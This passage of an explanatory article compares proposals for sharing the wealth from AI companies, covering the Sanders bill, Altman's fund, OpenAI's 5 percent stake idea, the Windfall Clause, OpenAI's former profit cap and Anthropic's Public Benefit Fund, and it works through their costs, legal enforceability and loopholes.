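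Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought. That is true, but shares that pay no dividends don't give people income to live on.

The Next Web reports that Altman first pitched voluntary government stakes in AI firms to the Trump administration in early 2025. By July 2026 the proposed stake was 5 percent, a tenth of the figure in the Sanders bill. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes very preliminary talks about giving the government that share of OpenAI. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic, Google and Meta would each also contribute 5 percent to a fund modeled on Alaska's. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the three had indicated it would take part.

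Sanders's $7 trillion estimate implies that the AI companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. The table applies all three plans to that amount, leaving out Altman's taxes on land and other companies. It assumes that the 5 percent stake would also pay out 5 percent of its value each year.

| | Altman's fund | Sanders bill | OpenAI's 5% idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake taken | 2.5% every year | 50% at once | 5% at once |
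| Public share after ten years | 22%, if citizens keep their shares | 50% | 5% |
| Yearly payment | $350 billion in shares | $350 billion in cash, if available | $35 billion in cash, if available |

OpenAI's version would pay each person about $100 a year. Altman's plan and the Sanders bill would make equal yearly payments, because 5 percent of a half stake is 2.5 percent of the company. Owners would lose far more under the Sanders bill at first, but Altman's tax would continue indefinitely and would take half of a company after about 27 years.

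A one-time tax that takes existing shares does little to discourage new investment if investors believe it won't be repeated. The Sanders bill gives them reason to doubt that, because new companies would owe half their stock once their AI sales passed $200 million. A founder with sales of $190 million would therefore have a strong incentive to stop growing or sell the company.

### Bailouts, regulation and public opinion

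Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that public stakes would give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. Sanders's bill bans using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still use other money, and millions of voters who expected a yearly check would want the companies rescued.

Other critics worry about regulation. Axios notes that a stake would give the government a financial interest when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The 5 percent offer became public days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6, Tom's Hardware reported. The concern is easy to overstate for a 5 percent stake, because the government already collects 21 percent of corporate profits in tax and regulates tobacco while taxing it heavily. A 50 percent stake would create a much bigger conflict of interest, although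 the Sanders bill tries to counter it by letting the public's directors put safety first.

Another problem, according to American Action Forum, is that the same shareholder would own half of every major competitor. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating the companies, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the public's directors have the same goals. This is a good objection, because a fund that owned half of two rivals would gain nothing when one took customers from the other, and would lose when they cut prices. Small holdings with no votes would avoid most of this problem, but would give up public control.

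Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69 percent of survey respondents supported forcing AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund. Some of that support might disappear if people learned that the plan would dilute the shares in their own retirement accounts.

The politics are less favorable to Sanders's version. Columbia Gorge News found no cosponsors listed the day after the text came out. President Trump has said the administration would look into government stakes in AI firms, and Vice President Vance has said the president prefers equity to cash payouts. The administration already holds 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, so a modest, negotiated stake seems more likely than a compulsory 50 percent stake.

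### Is ownership harder to take away than cash?

Workers have leverage because they can strike and because employers and governments need what they produce. If AI does all the work, people lose that leverage, and those who control the machines may see little reason to keep supporting them. Trammell and Ho trace the argument back to the Industrial Revolution, when factories needed educated workers who lived close together, which also helped them organize and demand the vote. On this view, a basic income could disappear once its recipients had nothing to bargain with.

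Trammell and Ho, who work at the research group Epoch AI, rank proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. Philanthropy gives them none, and a UBI gives them a little because they still elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, also called a public wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder. Universal basic capital puts the shares in people's own names. At the far end, citizens would own machines with kill switches and could turn them off, much as striking workers withdraw their labor. The Sanders bill creates a sovereign wealth fund. Altman's plan is closer to universal basic capital, despite the word "fund" in its name.

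Trammell and Ho think the argument about lost leverage may be too fatalistic, since every developed country supports large groups whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. That example is less reassuring than it looks, because older people vote in large numbers and most of the workers who pay for pensions expect to need one. A small group of machine owners would not expect to need the support they paid for.

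Ownership has some advantages. Shareholders keep their claim on a company's dividends if it moves abroad, while a government may lose the ability to tax it. US law also protects property better than benefits. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right in future Social Security payments.

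A public wealth fund has little of this protection, because the government owns the shares. Congress could redirect the income with an ordinary law, and under the Sanders bill it could decline to approve the year's payment. Alaska still has its fund, but state politicians influence the dividend, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Shares in people's own names are safer, but only for those who can afford to keep them. Under Altman's plan, someone with other income could save $8,500 of shares a year and have $85,000 after a decade, even if prices never rose. Someone who lived on the payment would have to sell the shares each year and would have none left if Congress repealed the tax. A ban on selling would preserve the shares, but owners could then spend only the dividends. At a 2 percent yield, $85,000 of shares would pay $1,700 a year.

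Holdings large enough to live on would therefore take decades to build at 2.5 percent a year, or require a much larger transfer at the start. If the argument about leverage is right, that transfer should happen while employers still need workers. This counts against Altman's growth trigger, which would delay the full rate until the economy had grown by 50 percent.

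## The Windfall Clause and voluntary profit-sharing by AI companies

Companies can commit to sharing their profits without legislation, which basic income and compulsory share transfers require. The Windfall Clause would be a binding contract to share extreme future profits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it into a detailed plan in *The Windfall Clause*.

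### What a company would owe

The donation depends on a company's yearly profit before income tax, compared with gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of all countries. The schedule that sets the amount is called the windfall function. O'Keefe and colleagues give this one as an illustration:

| Slice of profit, measured against GWP | Share of that slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
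| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax brackets. A company with profits of 2 percent of gross world product (GWP) owes nothing on the first 0.1 percent of GWP, 1 percent on the next 0.9 percent and 20 percent on the last 1 percent. That comes to 0.209 percent of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits. Because each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, a company that earns more always keeps more. The small payments in the second bracket are partly meant to give the recipients time to get organized and to make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

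Today's most profitable technology companies would owe very little. Gross world product was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, so payments would start at $117 billion of profit. In financial years ending between September 2025 and January 2026, Alphabet made roughly $160 billion before tax, Nvidia $140 billion and Apple $130 billion. They would have owed about $430 million, $230 million and $130 million, a total of about 10 cents per person worldwide. A company that made $300 billion would owe $1.8 billion. Anthropic is well below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, equivalent to $67 billion a year before any costs.

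The sums become large only when profits pass 1 percent of GWP:

| Yearly profit | Share of GWP | Donation | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.17 trillion | 1% | $10.5 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.34 trillion | 2% | $245 billion | 10.5% |
| $11.7 trillion | 10% | $2.1 trillion | 18.1% |

The clause would therefore raise large sums mainly if a single company captured most of the profits. If ten companies each earned 1 percent of GWP, they would owe a combined $105 billion, a twentieth of what one company with the same total profit would owe. AI could replace a great deal of human labor without triggering large payments if several developers, or the many firms that use their models, shared the gains.

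### Why a company would promise early

A company that signs the Windfall Clause gets the benefits immediately. O'Keefe and colleagues expect goodwill from customers, an advantage in hiring researchers who care about social responsibility, and less risk that governments will tax the company heavily or seize it. They cite a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. The company was worried about nationalization, so in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

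Under the Windfall Clause, a company would pay later, if at all. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion that year and every year after. Because future money is worth less than money today, they discount the payments by 10 percent a year and arrive at a present cost of $649 million, about 1.6 times what the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, but the usual method is to divide by 1.1, which gives $1.08 billion.

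The promise is cheap only while the windfall is unlikely and far away. If a company had a 10 percent chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, instead of a 1 percent chance in 41, the promise would cost $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their project time-sensitive, since a company that sees a clear path to a windfall has less reason to sign.

### The case under US corporate law

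Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the corporation's interest. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business judgment but require donations to be reasonable. As a guide, they have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, which is 10 percent of taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this question, the parties disagreed about whether a gift was worth 7 percent of the company's net income or 15 to 17 percent. The court found the gift reasonable without deciding which figure was correct.

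A donation of 18 percent of profits would be at or beyond the edge of that range. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the commitment by its expected cost on the day the directors signed it. They compare it to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, which nobody could have known when the board approved them.

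The comparison is a good one for a company that signs early, but directors who accepted an expected cost of $207 billion would find that much harder to justify. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, would have more freedom to do so. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose.

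### Would a likely winner sign?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company may not be able to keep all of a windfall, because mass unemployment alongside enormous profits would create intense pressure for taxes or expropriation. If the company expects to lose the money anyway, it might as well get credit for giving it away. That is plausible, but a company rich enough to trigger the clause could also spend heavily on lobbying against such taxes.

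In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modeled companies that are racing to build transformative AI and must decide whether to join a windfall clause. They found that companies gain from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. Companies in the model rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are.

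A commitment to share windfall profits could remove a company's financial incentive to cut corners on safety. For example, if two companies compete for a prize of $100 billion and each has an even chance, a careful company expects $50 billion. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning to 70 percent, but adds a 20 percent risk of a disaster that destroys the prize and costs the company another $20 billion. It then expects $52 billion. If the winner had to donate 40 percent of the prize, the careful company would expect $30 billion and the careless one $29.6 billion.

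A 10 percent donation would not be enough in this example, because the careless company would still come out ahead, by $46.4 billion to $45 billion. Under the illustrative windfall function, a company donates 40 percent of its profits only when they reach about a third of GWP. A clause meant to slow a race would therefore need much higher rates, which would also make companies more reluctant to sign.

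Another obstacle is that investors may prefer companies that haven't made such a promise. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in shares and letting the company sell new investors a class of stock with a prior claim on windfall profits. This would help the company raise money, but those investors would be paid before the public. The 2020 report concedes that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably distorted investment.

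### Ways to avoid paying

The obvious way for a company to escape a Windfall Clause is to book its profits elsewhere. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025), in *Extractive windfalls and profit shifting risks*, found that multinational oil, gas and mining companies book 18 percent of their profits in tax havens, where they do little real business. This helps them avoid taxes because each country taxes the profits declared there. A Windfall Clause could count the profits of the parent company and all its subsidiaries worldwide, so moving money between them would not change the total.

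A company that sold its AI to one that hasn't signed the clause would still owe a share of the sale price, because the price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that shareholders would lose from any sale below the AI's full value.

Their argument doesn't cover a spin-off, in which a company puts its AI business into a new firm and gives the shares to its existing shareholders. A spin-off has no buyer and no sale price. The contract would have to bind the new firm too. It could not easily bind employees who left to start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

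The AI safety researcher Jan Leike thought the incentive to find such gaps was the central difficulty. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profits and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to avoid the clause for one year. Under the illustrative function, the sum at stake would be about $2 trillion, which is still enough to hire every lawyer in the world.

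### What a court could do about a breach

O'Keefe and colleagues think the promise would be binding even if the recipients gave nothing in return, since American courts have traditionally favored promises to charities. John Bridge studied how the clause would work in several countries' courts and argues in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* that there is no satisfactory remedy if a developer breaks the contract.

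Will Greenman, commenting on Bridge's work, asks whether a court might base damages on what the promise was worth when the company signed it. The promise is lawful because its expected cost at signing is low, so damages set this way would also be low, and the company would probably profit most by breaking the contract and paying them. In the 2060 example, it could pay something like $649 million to escape a debt of $488 billion a year.

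Courts normally try to award what performance would have been worth, so this is a risk but not the most likely result. A company that had already reported windfall profits would owe a sum that is easy to calculate, and courts routinely order companies to pay debts. It would be harder to win a case against a company that moved its AI elsewhere before the profits arrived. As Greenman points out, a judge might not believe that a single business unit would soon be worth more than 1 percent of GDP. The contract could fix the damages in advance, though Greenman thinks the recipients would still prefer a court order making the company perform it.

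All of this assumes that courts can still control the company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients any AI that would help the company in litigation. They admit that none of this guarantees the rule of law. Their best suggestion is to give the recipients an ownership stake in advance, so that they don't have to sue for it.

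### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI adopted a similar commitment in 2019. It capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent.

OpenAI's cap on investor returns never produced a payout, and in October 2025 the company replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares that have no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

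Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the caps on all investors added up to $1 trillion. If the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing beyond its own holdings under the old arrangement, while a 26 percent stake would be worth $130 billion. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap, but only $2.6 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the extra shares added. In this example, leaving aside the extra shares, the stake is worth more than the old arrangement only if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion.

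OpenAI's change to its promise is also the best evidence on whether such promises last. It came after investors began to take very large profits seriously, which is when O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to lose interest. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated conditions before letting the change go ahead. A Windfall Clause would need someone with similar power to object if a company tried to change its commitment.

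### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Four months after the three-tier policy framework, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5 percent of the company's shares. Google promised its foundation roughly 1 percent of its equity when it went public in 2004. Including pledges by Anthropic's founders and staff, and the shares the company gives to match the staff's, about 20 percent of Anthropic's stock is meant for the public good.

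The board may add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises 50 percent above the last milestone, starting from the price in the initial public offering (IPO). According to the S-1 rule quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the closing price must have been above the new milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its average over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. Anthropic's IPO price was $83, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so the first three milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. If the board added the full amount each time, the fund would hold roughly 11 percent after the third.

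The fund has 846,840,960 shares, worth about $75 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91 reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A company under the illustrative Windfall Clause would have to earn about $1.5 trillion in one year to owe that much.

Shares can gain value even when the company reports a loss. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's $80 billion loss in the first half of 2026 came from its own rising value. The company had borrowed money through notes that could turn into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. A clause triggered by profit would have counted a large loss for the half-year, even though shareholders were getting richer. O'Keefe and colleagues had already suggested basing the Windfall Clause on market value or paying it in shares, partly because a company can't easily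 push down its market value without upsetting its investors.

A fund that holds shares may not have cash when people need it. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as ruling out dividends, so the fund would have to sell stock or give it away. If AI profits fell short of investors' expectations, much of the $75 billion would disappear before anyone received it.

The larger problem is that Anthropic still controls the shares. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, and the board decides what to distribute until it approves a governance structure. According to the passages Token Runner quotes, the shares may be donated, transferred or "otherwise sold". They don't count as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. Other shareholders give up little until the shares leave the fund, and the recipients have no contract to enforce. The milestones don't oblige the board to add anything.

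Anthropic's unusual board structure offers some protection. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold a special share that lets them outvote everyone else in elections for the other three. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

When Anthropic announced the 5 percent contribution on October 18, it said the contribution was subject to stockholder approval. Token Runner found that the S-1, filed eight days later, describes the shares as already contributed and doesn't mention a vote. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

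Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's promise to share. The IPO price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold at least $107 billion of stock. This is mild evidence against the fear that investors will avoid companies that make such promises, though it would be stronger if the promise were binding.

### One country or the whole world

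The Windfall Clause is meant to benefit everyone, while most public funds pay the residents of one country or state. A company with profits equal to 2 percent of gross world product would donate $245 billion, which is about $700 per person if divided among Americans, or $30 if divided among everyone in the world. Thirty dollars is at least ten days' income for someone at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

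O'Keefe and colleagues favor a global scheme because the AI companies will probably be based in rich countries, whose governments would spend any tax revenue mainly on their own citizens. Poorer countries could lose export industries to automation and have no way to tax the companies responsible. The same amount of money also helps poor people more than rich people.

The 2020 report sketches several distribution systems, including a Windfall Trust that would work much like a global basic income. A nonprofit also called the Windfall Trust has taken up the aim of an international institution to share AI wealth with everyone. A worldwide dividend large enough to matter in rich countries would require extraordinary profits. Paying every person $1,000 a year would cost $8.2 trillion, and under the illustrative function, a single company would have to earn about a fifth of gross world product to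 fund it.

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that cash should be the only use of the money, because the charity evaluator GiveWell rates some health programs, such as malaria prevention, as more cost-effective than cash grants. They also want recipients to have a say, perhaps by electing some of the people who run the fund or by being able to challenge its decisions in court.

One reason for a company to sign the clause is to avoid hostile taxes, but a promise to share the windfall worldwide is harder to defend at home. American voters who had lost their jobs would be unlikely to protect a company that sent them $30 a year, and Congress could tax the windfall regardless of the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, and suggest that an independent body decide which taxes qualify.

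Anthropic has left the choice open. It mentions large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations". It gives workers harmed by AI as an example of people the fund might help, but doesn't say in which countries.
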